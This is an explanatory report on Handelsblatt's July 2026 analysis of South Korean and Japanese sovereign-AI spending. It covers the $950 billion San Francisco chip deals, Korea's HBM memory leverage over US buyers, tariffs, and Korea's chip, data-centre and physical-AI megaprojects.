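# Handelsblatt's July 2026 analysis of South Korean and Japanese spending on sovereign AI

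## What Handelsblatt argued, and what it was responding to

In July 2026 the German business daily Handelsblatt published an analysis of South Korean and Japanese spending on artificial intelligence. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national strategy. President Lee Jae Myung, in office since June 2025, leads the policy in Korea, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, in office since October 2025, leads it in Japan. Neither country has an AI developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, the US companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. But AI developers depend on Korea, which produces most of the world's advanced memory chips, and on Japan, which supplies many of the materials that chipmakers use. The analysis came out after Korean and US companies had announced AI deals worth $950 billion at a summit in San Francisco.

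Handelsblatt put the two countries' combined spending at about 7,300 trillion won, or roughly $5 trillion. It argued that Korea and Japan want to become partners the United States cannot do without and to offer Asia an alternative to American and Chinese AI. It also said their methods differ, with Japan planning to spread 370 trillion yen over 17 strategic industries by 2040 and Korea emphasizing its own AI models. This account is based on a summary of the article's claims, not the German text, so it omits the headline, the author and anyone quoted.

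The two aims are hard to combine. A country makes itself essential to the United States by fitting into American supply chains, for instance by selling memory to Nvidia, the US company that designs most AI processors. To offer an alternative, it needs a product that a ministry in Jakarta or a bank in Hanoi could buy instead of an American one. Some spending may serve both aims, since a memory chip works in any company's server. A Korean language model trained on Nvidia processors is a harder case because it competes with American models but depends on American hardware.

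### Six weeks of announcements

On 19 June the newspaper Nikkei and the broadcaster NHK reported that Takaichi's government planned 370 trillion yen of public and private investment in 17 strategic fields by fiscal 2040. An Gwang-seop (2026), in *소버린AI는?*, a column for the technology site ZDNet Korea, compared the government's share to the water that primes a pump, since the state spends first and private investment should follow.

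On 29 June Lee announced three "megaprojects" for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment. The leaders of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, Korea's two big memory makers, joined Lee for the announcement. Digi.no's Norwegian report *Sør-Korea lanserer storsatsing på KI* said the programme would run for nearly ten years. Estimates of its size varied widely that day. In the morning, *Südkorea will Milliarden in Chips und KI stecken* (2026), in the Austrian magazine trend, cited media reports that the total could exceed 1,000 trillion won. By late evening, *超4755万亿韩元！* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put it at more than 4,755 trillion. Lee later gave the figure as "about 4,700 trillion won" in the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

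Lee made that declaration at the San Francisco AI Summit on 24 July. More than 230 people attended, according to the Korean government's account, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026). They included the chief executives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Broadcom, and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. Kim Yong-bom, Lee's policy chief, announced that the companies had agreed to pursue a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion, along with joint work on data centres and physical AI. In The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment*, Kim tied the agreements to "every core area of the three megaprojects", presenting the summit as bringing foreign partners into the June plan.

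Handelsblatt's article appeared later that month. Direction générale du Trésor's *Veille économique et financière* (2026), the French Treasury's bulletin on the two economies for 27–31 July, reported that the United States had raised tariffs on Japanese and Korean imports to as much as 12.5%. Such tariffs give both governments a reason to want to be hard to replace.

### What sovereign AI means

Both countries want what is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control with its own models, data, computers or companies. People disagree about which of these a country needs. In *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, Tanabe (2025) defined it as the ability of a country or company to develop and operate AI independently, using its own data and technology and relying on outsiders as little as possible. Tanabe listed several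 motives, including national security, control over data, the health of domestic industry and the wish for AI that suits local culture.

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) gave a blunter reason in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. They argued that businesses and governments everywhere increasingly rely on American frontier models, the most capable available, and that access to them is "at the mercy of Anthropic, OpenAI, and the United States government". Their example was a temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Their analysis dates from September, but An had already raised the same worry in June, asking whether the AI that Koreans use today will still be available tomorrow.

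To see what a country would have to control, it helps to take AI apart into layers:

- **Chips** include the processors that do the arithmetic and the memory that holds the numbers they work on.
- **Data centres** house the chips by the thousand and need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
- **Models** are the trained systems themselves. A foundation model is a large one, trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications.
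- **Data** is what developers train the models on. Control of this layer decides how well a model handles Korean or Japanese, and whether sensitive records leave the country.
- **Applications** are the products that people and firms use, such as a chatbot, a tool for hospital records or the software that steers a factory robot.

Korea, for example, is strong in part of one layer and buys much of the rest from abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix control roughly 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply Korea with 260,000 of its Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor on which most AI runs. According to An, the government was to buy 50,000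 of them for a national computing centre and for developing Korean foundation models, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver were to take 200,000. Korean officials described this as building sovereign AI, although Korean firms had neither designed nor made any of the GPUs. The memory business also depends on imports, including the Dutch lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon and many key materials from Japan.

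An concluded that being a good supplier does not make a country sovereign, however much it earns from exports. That seems right, though Nvidia needs Korean memory much as Korea needs Nvidia's GPUs, and the first of Handelsblatt's two aims is plausible only because of this mutual need. An also granted that securing 260,000 GPUs during a worldwide shortage was a real achievement.

Companies use the word "sovereign" broadly. NAVER (2026) announced on 25 July that it would expand "Korea's sovereign AI factory infrastructure" at its data centre in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts. The site and operator are Korean, but the computing platform is Nvidia's and the third partner, Brookfield, is a Canadian asset manager. The label fits if sovereignty means keeping data and computers on national soil, but not if it requires domestic chips.

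The disagreement over layers bears on the contrast Handelsblatt drew between the two countries. A column in the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제 (Herald Business) described two aims behind the Korean government's idea of sovereign AI. The economic aim is for Korea to become a global alternative to American and Chinese foundation models, and the security aim is to be able to stop sensitive national data from leaking abroad. On that understanding, the main goal is to have the model. The Korean columnist An took the opposite view, arguing that the model is only the end product and that sovereignty lies in keeping the whole supply chain at home or in friendly countries. An's main example was Japan's 370 trillion yen, much of which would go to robots, telecommunications and materials, and little to a Japanese ChatGPT. An had therefore made half of Handelsblatt's contrast a month before Handelsblatt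 did, and had counted it in Japan's favour.

### Trillions, Billionen and exchange rates

The sums in this story pass through four languages and four currencies, which makes errors easy. In this report, a trillion is a million million (10¹²), which is *jo* in Korean, *chō* in Japanese and *Billion* in German. An English billion is a *Milliarde* in German, and a thousand trillion is a *Billiarde*, so a German newspaper would write Handelsblatt's total as 7.3 *Billiarden* won. Translating the German *Billion* as the English "billion" makes a sum a thousand times too small. Currency conversion can also introduce errors. The column in 헤럴드경제 equated 200 billion won of public money with $7.35 billion, when at July's exchange rate it was about $138 million.

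Three published figures give workable exchange rates for July 2026. Kim converted $950 billion into 1,375 trillion won, which implies about 1,447 won to the dollar. The Direction générale du Trésor's bulletin recorded the yen falling past 163 to the dollar in the last week of July, which prompted intervention to support both the yen and the won. For the euro, trend equated 1,000 trillion won with about €569 billion, or about 1,757 won to the euro. That rate dates from 29 June, so the euro column below is the roughest.

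| Sum | Won | Yen | US dollars | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handelsblatt's total for both countries | 7,300 trillion | 820 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Korea's three megaprojects (Lee's figure) | 4,700 trillion | 530 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Japan's plan for 17 industries | 3,290 trillion | 370 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| San Francisco deals | 1,375 trillion | 155 trillion | 0.95 trillion | 0.78 trillion |

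In June, An converted Japan's 370 trillion yen to about 3,500 trillion won. At late-July exchange rates, the same plan comes to about 3,290 trillion won, around $145 billion less. At either rate, Japan's plan and Korea's megaprojects together come to about 8,000 trillion won or more, so Handelsblatt's 7,300 trillion is not simply the sum of the two headline figures.

### How others read the summit

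Much of the business press attributed the San Francisco agreements to American companies' shortage of chips and gave Korea's grand strategy little role. Cherney and Yang (2026), reporting for Reuters, wrote that demand for chips and computing infrastructure was outrunning supply and pushing technology companies into closer partnerships with Korea's memory makers. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it likewise described the agreements as the latest move by US AI firms to reserve Korean chip capacity early. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, wrote that the initiatives mostly involved American companies buying high-end memory.

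Silicon Valley investors and analysts interviewed for *李在明舊金山經濟外交* (Central News Agency, Taiwan, 2026) saw the summit as Korea starting to carry out its three megaprojects. They also took it as a signal of how much technology companies will keep spending on equipment, the main concern of shareholders in chip companies.

Writers on foreign policy came closer to Handelsblatt's question of what Seoul wants. Draudt-Véjares (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw President Lee's tour of San Francisco and then South America as evidence that Korean diplomacy is turning away from Pyongyang and towards industrial networks and computing. In April, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) had argued in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* that Seoul aligns itself with the United States to gain industrial and geopolitical leverage, and does not regard alignment as its final goal. They left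 open whether that balance can hold. Chanlett-Avery and Lee called Korea indispensable to the global AI ecosystem and suited to bridge major and middle powers. They also thought President Lee was seeking other partners as a hedge against an unpredictable Trump administration. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave Korea a narrower role, as the country that can connect American innovation with real-world deployment.

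Some European coverage of the June plan had been more combative. *450 Milliarden Euro* (2026), in the northern German regional paper Walsroder Zeitung, ran under a headline about Korea's biggest tech offensive "against the USA and China". ntv's *Südkorea will mit "dreifacher Achse" KI-Dominanz sichern* (2026) described South Korea as seeking AI dominance, and added that critics doubted Lee's motives for steering the investment to regions far from Seoul. Handelsblatt's version, in which Korea courts the United States while preparing an alternative to it, is subtler and closer to Carnegie's analysis.

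Most accounts of the summit concentrated on Korea, but Handelsblatt put Japan beside it and gave the two countries a shared ambition in Asia. Lee's words support what the newspaper said about the United States better than what it said about Asia. In the declaration, Lee promised that Korea would become "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain", and the next day, by Nguyen's account, he asked the United States to be a steady partner of an "irreplaceable" Korea. The closest he came to the idea of an alternative was an offer to help other countries develop "AI tools suited to each country's language, culture and industrial environment". The declaration does not mention Japan, China or Asia, and Lee delivered it to American chief executives whose investment he was asking for.

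Some outside evidence suggests that buyers might want an alternative, at least to China. In the report Digi.no carried in June, Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that people are less keen to depend too much on Chinese chips, and that Korean suppliers now want to take advantage of that. Su was talking about chips, where Korea is already strong, whereas Handelsblatt thought Korea was emphasizing models.

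## The San Francisco deals and the aim of becoming an essential US partner

Most of the $950 billion is what American companies would pay Korean companies for chips over five years. "This is not an investment," Kim Yong-bom, President Lee's policy chief, said at the briefing after the summit, according to The Korea Herald. He described the agreements as advance orders in which the buyers commit to taking the memory if Korean makers produce it.

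SK Group signed letters of intent with Nvidia, and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom. Such documents record what the parties hope to do and usually leave them free to buy less than planned, or nothing. Whether the deals support Handelsblatt's claim about Korea and the United States depends on what the companies have signed since, and on whether selling memory gives Korea any leverage over the buyers.

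### The chip agreements

SK Group, the conglomerate that owns SK Hynix and the phone operator SK Telecom, accounts for $750 billion of the total. More than $500 billion of that is a partnership with Nvidia. AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership with US* (2026) reports that officials in Seoul counted the full $750 billion as memory chips for US companies. NVIDIA (2026) described its part more broadly, as an AI infrastructure plan that also includes a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts, which SK Telecom would build with Nvidia equipment.

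The $500 billion figure combines payments that run in opposite directions, since Nvidia would pay SK Hynix for memory and SK Telecom would pay Nvidia for processors. A rough calculation suggests that memory is still the larger part. Nam and Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* that Naver has lined up $10 billion for a 200-megawatt data centre and will have to raise more. At that price a gigawatt costs at least $50 billion, so SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts would cost $100 billion or more, leaving up to $400 billion for memory.

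The two companies had already unveiled part of the Nvidia deal, a memory supply agreement, in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership*. Under that agreement, SK Hynix and Nvidia jointly develop memory for particular products. These include the Vera Rubin AI supercomputer, a personal computer and a computer for robots, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site.

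SK's other customers make up the remaining $250 billion or so. Microsoft is one of them, but according to Nam and Lee, it agreed only to explore how SK Hynix might supply it with server memory over the medium to long term.

Samsung's $200 billion memorandum is with Broadcom, which designs custom AI processors for companies such as Google and Meta. In *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력*, a report for the Korean site iNews24, 박 (2026) described what Samsung would sell by 2030. Besides supplying HBM, it would manufacture Broadcom's chips on its most advanced production lines, at 2 nanometres and below, and package them, joining processor and memory into one unit. Taiwan's TSMC dominates foundry work, the manufacture of chips designed by other companies, so the memorandum is partly a chance for Samsung to catch up.

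Accounts of the Samsung deal differ on its value. The Reuters report in DealStreetAsia's *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals* put it at "up to" $200 billion, while Telecompaper's *Samsung and Broadcom expand chip collaboration for AI infrastructure* reported that the companies expected more than $200 billion. The difference matters little until there is a contract, and according to 조 (2026), in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, Samsung and Broadcom had only begun talks towards contracts of that size.

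| Agreement | Value or size | Who pays | Period | Form in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | More than $500 billion | Nvidia pays SK Hynix for memory; SK Telecom pays Nvidia for processors | Five years; data centre from 2027 | Letters of intent |
| SK Hynix and other buyers, including Microsoft | Up to $250 billion | Buyers pay SK Hynix | Five years | Agreement to pursue supply |
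| Samsung and Broadcom | About $200 billion | Broadcom pays Samsung | To 2030 | Memorandum |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield | $10 billion | Nvidia invests $1 billion; Brookfield finances up to $9 billion; Naver buys Nvidia processors | Not stated | Brookfield's part is non-binding |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | 1 gigawatt | Not stated | Not stated | Memorandum |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services | Gigawatt scale | Not stated | Not stated | Expansion of an existing partnership |
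| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | No figure | Korean firms pay to use Claude | Not stated | Strategic partnership |
| Hyundai and Nvidia | No figure | Joint development | Not stated | Joint plan |

### Data centres, robots and software

Kim said that Korean and foreign companies would pursue data centres in Korea with a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts and roughly 2 million GPUs. SK Telecom has the largest share. It gets priority access to Vera Rubin systems for the Nvidia project, and it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on a gigawatt-scale site. It also agreed with Amazon Web Services to extend their partnership from a data centre in Ulsan to other parts of the country. Kim reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might go to 2 or even 3 gigawatts, and that Amodei had told President Lee that "regulatory approvals are key".

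Naver's project is smaller but further advanced. The enlarged site in Sejong will hold about 100,000 GPUs, according to Nvidia's running account of the summit, and Naver eventually wants a gigawatt of capacity there. Nvidia is investing $1 billion in a customer, since Naver will fill the building with Nvidia's processors.

The remaining agreements include no price. Samsung SDS, Samsung's information technology company, will sell Anthropic's Claude models to Korean businesses and train engineers to run them. Hyundai and Nvidia will develop a standard robot that universities and start-ups can use to build and test their own designs. Hyundai will also keep making cars at its factory in the US state of Georgia for Waymo, the American self-driving taxi company. MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026) also reported a memorandum between Korea's science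 ministry and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival, on computing systems that combine different kinds of processor. That would give Korea a second source of processors, though it would also be American.

In the data-centre deals, Korea is mainly the customer and the host. It provides land, electricity, permits and builders, while the United States supplies the processors, the cloud services and, in Anthropic's case, the models. The Diplomat (2025) had already found Korea heavily reliant on foreign cloud companies. Korea's contribution is also uncertain. Draudt-Véjares and Lee noted that more than half of the grid projects planned by the state electricity company, KEPCO, are running late, largely because of slow permits.

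President Lee's San Francisco declaration, which was a speech and not an agreement between governments, tied the two kinds of deal together. Korea would be both a manufacturing base for AI chips and "a global AI test bed and production platform", as quoted in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026). Korean factories, cities and logistics centres would adopt AI early, and developers would use the resulting data to improve their systems. If this worked, American companies would want to be in Korea for more than its existing memory business, but that part of the plan is still a hope.

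### What the companies have signed since July

The clearest evidence since the summit came on 28 October, when SK Hynix presented its third-quarter results. The company had signed long-term supply contracts with 14 customers, as 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The contracts normally last five years, and some customers have asked for longer. Prices move with the market within a range the two sides agree in advance. Customers also pay deposits, so withdrawing costs them money. Together the contracts take up more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

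These are real contracts, much closer to Kim's description than the July papers were, and their size fits the July announcement. The $750 billion works out at $150 billion a year. SK Hynix's revenue for the quarter was 104.6 trillion won, or about $79 billion at the exchange rate used in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). That is equivalent to about $315 billion a year, so a customer group spending $150 billion a year would account for a little under half of current sales. The comparison is rough, because prices and output will change and the $750 billion includes a data centre, but it makes the headline figure believable.

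SK Hynix did not name the 14 customers, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's letter of intent has become a contract. Nam wrote that all 14 were cloud providers, which would exclude Nvidia. 권 quotes the company as saying on its call with investors that the 14 "include" large cloud providers, so Nvidia could be among them. SK Hynix has settled next year's HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*.

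SK Hynix told investors that it was shipping HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, on the schedule agreed with customers, and that a new plant in Cheongju would reach full output by the end of the year. The October disclosures cover only SK Hynix, so they do not show whether Samsung and Broadcom have turned their memorandum into contracts. SK Telecom's data centre with Nvidia is due to open in 2027.

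### How memory could give Korea leverage

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a processor has to read a large share of them from memory to produce each word of an answer. Suppose a model has 100 billion one-byte numbers and the processor must read them all for every word. Memory that delivers one terabyte a second allows ten readings a second, so a single user gets about ten words a second, however fast the processor calculates. Operators partly compensate by using each reading to answer many users, but memory speed still sets a limit.

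HBM raises that limit by making the connection much wider. Under the industry standard for HBM4, each stack of chips has 2,048 data lines, each carrying up to 8 gigabits a second, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second. A common type of server memory module has 64 data lines and delivers around 50 gigabytes a second, one fortieth as much. A processor with too little HBM spends much of its time waiting for data, so Nvidia does depend on Korean HBM. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was flattering his hosts when he told the summit that Nvidia would not have been able to invent its AI supercomputers without it.

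The only large-volume makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. The two Korean companies hold roughly 90% of the market, but it is less clear which of them leads. Huang called SK Hynix Nvidia's largest memory partner and said it would remain so, EM360Tech reported. But the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. A shift between the two doesn't change Korea's share, but it lets buyers use one Korean supplier to bargain with the other.

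A buyer that wanted to leave both Samsung and SK Hynix would have to wait for a replacement to pass its tests and then for a supplier to make enough of it. Testing can take months and follows a long period of development. According to Draudt-Véjares and Lee, Samsung's HBM4 passed Google's quality test in December 2025, and Samsung began mass production in February. By May it was already sending customers samples of the next version. A rival that misses one generation may therefore get another chance fairly soon, although an existing supplier has a head start when it designs products jointly with the buyer, as SK Hynix does with Nvidia.

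Building enough capacity takes longer. SK Hynix expects the worldwide memory shortage to last through 2030, because new plants take years to build and each generation of chips is harder to make. It said that its HBM and its DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, were effectively sold out through 2029, counting contracts and advanced negotiations, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Although SK Hynix gains from making buyers anxious, its forecasts suggest that a large American company could qualify another supplier within a year or two but could not replace Korean volumes before about the end of the decade.

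Buyers can also use less memory in each processor. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cited media reports that Nvidia had lowered its speed requirement for HBM4 and would use some stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve. The same 120 chips make ten stacks of twelve or fifteen stacks of eight, so a company can equip more processors, each with less memory. SK Hynix took this as proof that demand exceeds supply, which is a fair reading, but the change also shows that a customer under pressure can redesign its product to need less from each supplier.

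For the South Korean government, unlike SK Hynix, the harder problem is how to use the advantage. A supplier gains political leverage only if it can credibly refuse to supply, or attach conditions. SK Hynix has promised more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028 to particular customers, so the government could withhold that memory only by making the company break its contracts. President Lee also promised American executives that Korea would be a "reliable supply chain partner", which is the opposite of a threat. Anthropic and OpenAI want that reliability. Amodei said Anthropic had signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said OpenAI had urged SK to sell to it directly.

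### What Japan supplies

Japan took no part in the San Francisco deals, and its role in the AI supply chain is less visible because its companies mostly sell to chipmakers. Japanese firms make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits onto them. Tokyo Electron is the leading maker of the machines that apply and develop photoresist. Disco makes machines that grind memory chips thin enough to stack, and Advantest makes equipment that tests AI processors and memory. SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC all rely on suppliers like these.

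A dispute between the two countries gives some idea of how much leverage such a position provides. In July 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War, Tokyo tightened controls on exports to Korea of photoresist and two other materials for making chips and displays. The controls alarmed Seoul and gave it a reason to buy less from Japan, but Korean chip production continued. Korean companies looked for other suppliers, and their government funded domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023 without having won the legal concessions it wanted.

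The episode is relevant to Handelsblatt's claim because the claim treats the two countries as pursuing one aim. Korean memory depends on Japanese materials, so an American company that depends on SK Hynix also depends on Japan. The two governments would have more influence in Washington if they acted together. But the dispute over forced labour remains unresolved and could disrupt joint research, as the analyst Donggak Heo warned in *Testing the Japan-South Korea-US Techno-Alliance* (2026), an essay carried by QOSHE.

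### The case for mutual dependence

Several specialists on the alliance think the United States needs Korea at least as much as the deals suggest. Sung-han Kim, a former South Korean national security adviser, argued for CSIS that America leads in inventing AI but has lost much of the manufacturing base it would need to use AI in factories, robots and weapons. China is strong in this area. In his view, Washington cannot win the competition by itself, and Korea can supply batteries, nuclear power stations and robots as well as memory. In *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Harold (2025) likewise counted Korea's control over inputs to the AI supply chain among its strengths as a partner against China.

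Chanlett-Avery and Lee, who also consider Korea indispensable, left open whether thriving business between companies would improve relations between the two governments. So far there is little evidence that it does. Korea's strength has shown up much more clearly in prices than in American policy. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, an extraordinary margin for a manufacturer, and American customers largely paid for it.

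### Tariffs and investment pledges

On 24 July, the day of the summit, Washington introduced new duties on goods from 60 economies, saying they did too little to keep out products of forced labour. For Japan and Korea, the new duty tops up the ordinary one to a combined 12.5%, as the Direction générale du Trésor explained. For Taiwan and the European Union, the ceiling is 10%. Cars, steel, aluminium, copper and some advanced chips fall under separate duties, which limits the damage but also means that the new ceiling does not protect some of Japan's and Korea's most important exports. Korea's share of the HBM market did not secure it the best terms available. That does not show that supply leverage is worthless, because Taiwan, which got the lower ceiling, is also an essential AI supplier through TSMC, the maker of Nvidia's processors.

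Further duties may follow from a separate investigation that the United States opened in March into industrial overcapacity in 16 economies, including Japan and South Korea. The Japanese government expressed regret over the July decision, and the South Korean government said it would keep negotiating to hold the combined rate on South Korean goods to no more than 15%.

In 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and Korea pledged $350 billion, as part of trade deals that lowered American tariffs. The US Supreme Court struck down many of those tariffs in February 2026, but the pledges remained in place. By March Japan had started on $36 billion of its total, or about 7%, and Heo wrote that this increased the pressure on Seoul to begin paying. The pledges are separate from the San Francisco deals, which mostly bring money into Korea. The two countries pledged the combined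 $900 billion largely to avoid American tariffs, which also casts doubt on how indispensable they are to the United States.

Heo saw a contradiction in American policy because the US government is asking Korea and Japan to tie their chip and AI industries more closely to the United States while threatening their exports. Korean companies already face falling sales of components to China and rising costs at their new American factories. If Washington demands investment and imposes tariffs as well, Heo argued, President Lee will struggle to justify the arrangement to Korean voters. That gives Washington some reason for restraint, though Korea gets less leverage from domestic anger than from a shortage of memory chips.

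### Agreements between the governments

Washington has also signed agreements that treat both countries as partners in AI. In October 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with each. Korea's is a memorandum of understanding that promises cooperation "across the full stack of AI hardware, models, software, applications, and standards". Draudt-Véjares and Lee quoted this passage and took it as a sign that the United States needs Korea in order to lead in AI. In December 2025 both countries also joined the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on securing the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres.

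Pax Silica brings together countries that control important parts of the supply chain, which amounts to the United States admitting that it cannot supply everything itself. Yet neither Pax Silica nor the Technology Prosperity Deals protected Japan or Korea from the July duties. Sung-han Kim's main proposal for the alliance was a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and chips, led jointly by the US National Security Council and the Korean presidential office. Seoul would have less need for such a dialogue if the existing agreements already gave it a regular say in American decisions.

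### Depending on Nvidia, and how long the advantage may last

Korea's dependence on Nvidia adds to the pressure from the tariffs. Nvidia buys Korean memory, supplies the processors for Korea's largest planned data centre, invests in Naver and works with Hyundai on robots. Each project gives Nvidia more business in Korea and makes Korea's AI plans more dependent on one American company. The AMD memorandum and Samsung's work with Broadcom reduce that dependence a little. But if Washington restricted sales of advanced processors to Korea, as it has to China, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would all have to comply.

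Draudt-Véjares and Lee see Korea's alignment as a deliberate bid for leverage and judge that memory chips give it an advantage in the near term. But they warn that the strategy could backfire on Korea as the smaller partner. If the United States withdrew from the region or became even more demanding, Korea could be trapped in the system it had worked to join, with no other partner to turn to.

The advantage could also shrink. Micron is trying to catch up in HBM, and the American government would have obvious reasons to prefer an American supplier that could deliver enough. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* argued that countries gain lasting influence when their companies control standards, interfaces and platforms, and warned that Korean industry could otherwise become "admired but ultimately substitutable". HBM falls between the two. Any maker can follow its basic specifications,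 which are an industry standard, but the newest versions include parts designed for a particular customer, which makes a supplier harder to drop.

Investors have already worried about how long the boom will last. Korea's main share index fell by about 40% between 22 June and 30 July, even as SK Hynix reported record profits. The Direction générale du Trésor blamed renewed conflict in the Middle East, a reassessment of technology shares and growing concern about Chinese competition in memory chips. SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of its new factory buildings but, in case demand weakens, will install the equipment in stages as orders come in.

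## Korea's investment plan for chips, data centres and robots

SK Hynix's new factories are part of the three megaprojects that President Lee announced on 29 June. Companies would pay for nearly all the construction. The state would supply land, power and water, speed up permits, offer tax breaks and fund some research. Lee put an official from the presidential office in charge of all three projects, according to Caixin Global's *South Korea bets on chips and AI in sweeping industrial push* (2026).

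The government hopes the programme will revive a slowing economy. Korea's sustainable growth rate fell from 3.4% in 2013 to 1.9% in 2025, according to GR Korea's *Korea's Quantum Leap* (2026). Lee also wants to move industry out of the Seoul region, where about half of all Koreans live. The sums in this table come mainly from a report by the consultancy Samil PwC, *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026).

| Part | Sum (won) | Site | Timetable | Investors | State's part |
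|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory plants | 800 trillion | Gwangju Air Base, southwest | Target of 2030 or 2031 | Samsung and SK Hynix, 400 trillion each | Land, power, water, permits, tax breaks |
| HBM packaging | 81 trillion | Chungcheong, central Korea | Samsung began in November 2026 | Samsung and SK Hynix | Permits and infrastructure |
| Chip research | 30 trillion | Nationwide | 15 years | Mainly the state | Research money |
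| Data centres, first phase (8.4 GW) | 550 trillion | Ulsan, Donghae, Sejong and other cities | Around 2029 | SK, GS and Naver | Grid connections, special electricity tariff |
| Data centres, second phase (to 18.4 GW) | Over 1,000 trillion, probably including SK's first phase | SK's sites | 2035 | SK | As above |
| Physical AI | No total | Saemangeum; Daegu and North Gyeongsang | 2028 to 2030 | Hyundai and others | Research money, exemptions from regulation |

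### The chip plants

Samsung and SK Hynix would each build two chip factories (fabs) in the southwest. The four fabs would cost 800 trillion won in total, an average of 200 trillion won each, or about $138 billion at July's exchange rate. Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, pointed out that the total exceeds the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion won.

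Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, argued that Korea has to expand quickly to keep its lead. He said its share of the world DRAM market could otherwise fall from 61% to about 50%, according to Российская газета's *Южная Корея анонсировала "большой скачок" в эпоху ИИ* (2026). He also said the Seoul region was running short of power and water. The clusters there will still keep growing, and SK Hynix now plans to finish its fourth fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2033 instead of 2045. The government wants to double Korea's DRAM capacity within five years. The southwestern fabs will barely have opened by then, so most of the increase must come from existing clusters.

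Both companies left themselves able to change their plans. *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site* (Wang, 2026) reported that SK Hynix was still comparing the southwest with sites abroad three days before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, SK Hynix said it would spend its 400 trillion won in stages, depending on market demand and board approval, according to the Reuters summary *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The same summary reported that Samsung was considering Gwangju because it expected government help with electricity, water, staff and living conditions. These statements make the 800 trillion won closer to an upper estimate than a commitment.

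Chungcheong, between Seoul and the southwest, would get 81 trillion won for packaging HBM. Samsung plans to spend 56 trillion of that in Cheonan and Onyang, which leaves about 25 trillion for SK Hynix.

### The data centres

In the first phase, SK would build 5 gigawatts of data centres, the energy group GS 2.4 gigawatts at Donghae on the east coast, and Naver 1 gigawatt around Sejong. Korea's existing data centres total 2.57 gigawatts, according to Samil PwC, so the first phase would more than quadruple the country's capacity. The phase would cost 550 trillion won, or about 65 trillion won ($45 billion) per gigawatt, close to the price implied by Naver's San Francisco deal.

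SK would then expand from 5 to 15 gigawatts by 2035, bringing the three companies' total to 18.4 gigawatts. Bae put the investment through 2035 at more than 1,000 trillion won. At the first phase's cost per gigawatt, 15 gigawatts would cost about 980 trillion won, so Bae's figure probably covers all of SK's sites, including the first 5 gigawatts. Adding it to the 550 trillion won would then count those 5 gigawatts twice.

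The date for the first phase is also unclear. Bae said it would run through 2029, but according to Samil PwC's overview, the data centres will open in stages from 2029. On that schedule, the full 8.4 gigawatts would not be available until some way into the 2030s.

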